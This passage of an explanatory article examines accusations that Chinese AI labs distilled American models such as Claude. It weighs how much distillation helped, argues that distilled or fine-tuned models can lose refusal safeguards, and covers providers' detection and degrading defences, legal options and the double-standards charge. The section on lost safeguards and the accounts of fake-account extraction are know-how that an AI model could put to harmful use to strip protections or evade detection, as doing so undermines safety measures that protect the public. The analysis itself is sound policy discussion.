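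Even small amounts of data can be valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to bring out strong mathematical reasoning in a Qwen model. A competitor can also use a model for work other than writing answers. Anthropic says some of the prompts were meant to produce tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and Wildeford and Bearman add that a strong model can clean and score data a developer already has.

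### How much it helps

The US agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the accused companies' development strategy. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security favours sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of distillation. Wildeford and Bearman also consider distillation a serious threat but call its effect "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and don't always improve the result. A reader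 commented that their essay mostly treats capabilities as easy to transfer, and that the evidence doesn't support this. The comment links to an essay on the question in Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a prominent sceptic of the view that distillation has large effects.

Published experiments give both sides some support. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 produced large gains in small models, but none of them matched R1. That training used R1's full reasoning, whereas Anthropic hides Claude's. Claude's visible work on agent tasks is easier to collect, but when Yang, Tao and colleagues compared four teachers, the students trained on successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 performed worst. A large collection of answers from the best model therefore isn't automatically the best training data. Claude's data may still be useful to the accused companies, because their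 models are much larger than those students and may be better able to learn from Claude's way of working.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. This gap doesn't settle the question either, because a student that learns from released models will always be somewhat behind, and so will a developer with less computing power. The same article puts the US share of high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

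ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may have developed its models without distilling competitors' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to do so in 2023, well before the threat of US sanctions (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*). As of August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation, and models from several smaller companies that it had accused had overtaken ByteDance's. This fits the view that distillation helps a lot, but it is a single case based on a secondhand report, and the companies differ in many other ways. ByteDance could also have learned from rivals indirectly, through web text or open models.

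### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' protections, so dangerous abilities spread without those protections. Kratsios went further and accused distillers of deliberately removing them.

Developers protect a model by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts that misuse it. A student can't learn the filters or bans because they aren't part of the model's answers. It can learn to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and a company that asks mostly about coding will collect few. The argument that distillation strips out safeguards is sound in the sense that the student may lack them, although nobody has to remove them because the student never had them.

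The same problem can arise when the copying is authorised. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-32B, an open model, became much more willing to comply with harmful requests. Any developer who trains on a teacher's reasoning may have to add safety examples, as the Allen Institute did. A distilled model's safety therefore depends mainly on what its developer does next. If the developer releases the weights, others can remove the safeguards by further fine-tuning, whatever the source of the training data.

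The evidence about the accused companies' models is thin. Anthropic's February report gave no test results to support the claim about safeguards. In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. According to Ruberry, Anthropic had also warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. Such abilities would make weak safeguards more dangerous, but they don't show that distillation caused weak safeguards. A better test would train two versions of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare how often they comply with harmful requests.

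Wildeford and Bearman describe a less direct risk. Some American developers judge a release by how much danger it adds beyond what is already available. If distillation produces capable Chinese models with weak safeguards, these developers can justify weaker safeguards of their own.

### Providers' defences

Anthropic has built programs that look for signs of distillation, such as very large numbers of similar prompts on a few valuable subjects from coordinated accounts. It also shares information with other developers and cloud providers, and has tightened identity checks for the kinds of account distillers most often exploited. On several models, it restricted how accounts created from 31 August 2026 can reuse encrypted reasoning. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all customers. Some legitimate customers have to change their programs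 as a result.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argued in July that restrictions short of an outright ban would have little effect, because reselling access to American models in China is profitable and has many kinds of customers, including students and hobbyists. In October, Anthropic reported more encouraging early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was 10 to 100 times lower, which is the same reduction. Neither figure can include extraction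 that Anthropic failed to detect, and ordinary answers and agent work remain visible.

If the reduction lasts and other American providers achieve something similar, the progress of Chinese models will help show how much distillation matters. They should fall further behind if distillation really is the core of their development. The result won't be clear-cut, because the US announced further restrictions on chip sales to China on 16 November, which could also slow them down.

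### What the law covers

Distillation itself isn't illegal, as AsiaOne notes, but providers' contracts limit it. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A contract generally binds only those who accept it, so someone who finds a model's answers on a public website may not be bound by the provider's terms.

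Copyright offers providers little help. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright requires a human author, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If a model's answers aren't copyrighted, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods, and a student model mostly imitates how its teacher behaves.

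Trade secret law is less settled. Just Security describes treating a mass of model outputs as a trade secret as a novel idea, as do Wildeford and Bearman. An answer that a company sends to any paying customer seems hard to call secret. The case would probably be stronger for hidden reasoning, because the company takes steps to conceal it. Just Security considers the US law against unauthorised computer access a more direct fit, since the accused companies allegedly used false credentials. However, prosecutors could hardly enforce a judgment against people in China. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms.

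The US government could act sooner through trade policy. Just Security proposes first adding companies to the Entity List, which would require a licence to sell them American technology, and then imposing financial sanctions. The legal threshold for a listing is low, but a listing isn't always effective. The US listed Zhipu in January 2025 for its role in military modernisation, but the security agencies say the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

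Diplomatic concerns have also delayed government action. Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department was about to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but according to Uren the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent again warned of listings and financial sanctions.

### The charge of double standards

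American developers trained their models on text from the web, often without permission, and are still defending copyright lawsuits over it. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A company that claims the right to learn from other people's published text can't easily call it theft when others train on its models' output, but it can still complain about broken contracts and fake accounts.

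Just Security replies that the cases differ because the accused companies deliberately got around access restrictions, and because authors can sue American developers in American courts. It also argues that the government has an interest in keeping these abilities from the Chinese military whether or not the developers behaved well. This second argument gives the government a reason to act, but it doesn't answer the authors' complaint.

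China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation. NVIDIA, for one, has described training on reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. If the Chinese developers allow such use, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 under an open licence, it isn't equivalent to the distillation that US agencies allege. But if K3 did learn from Claude Fable 5, as the agencies claim, some of what it learned may have passed to NVIDIA's model and to K2-Horizon, whose developers also used K3 as a teacher.
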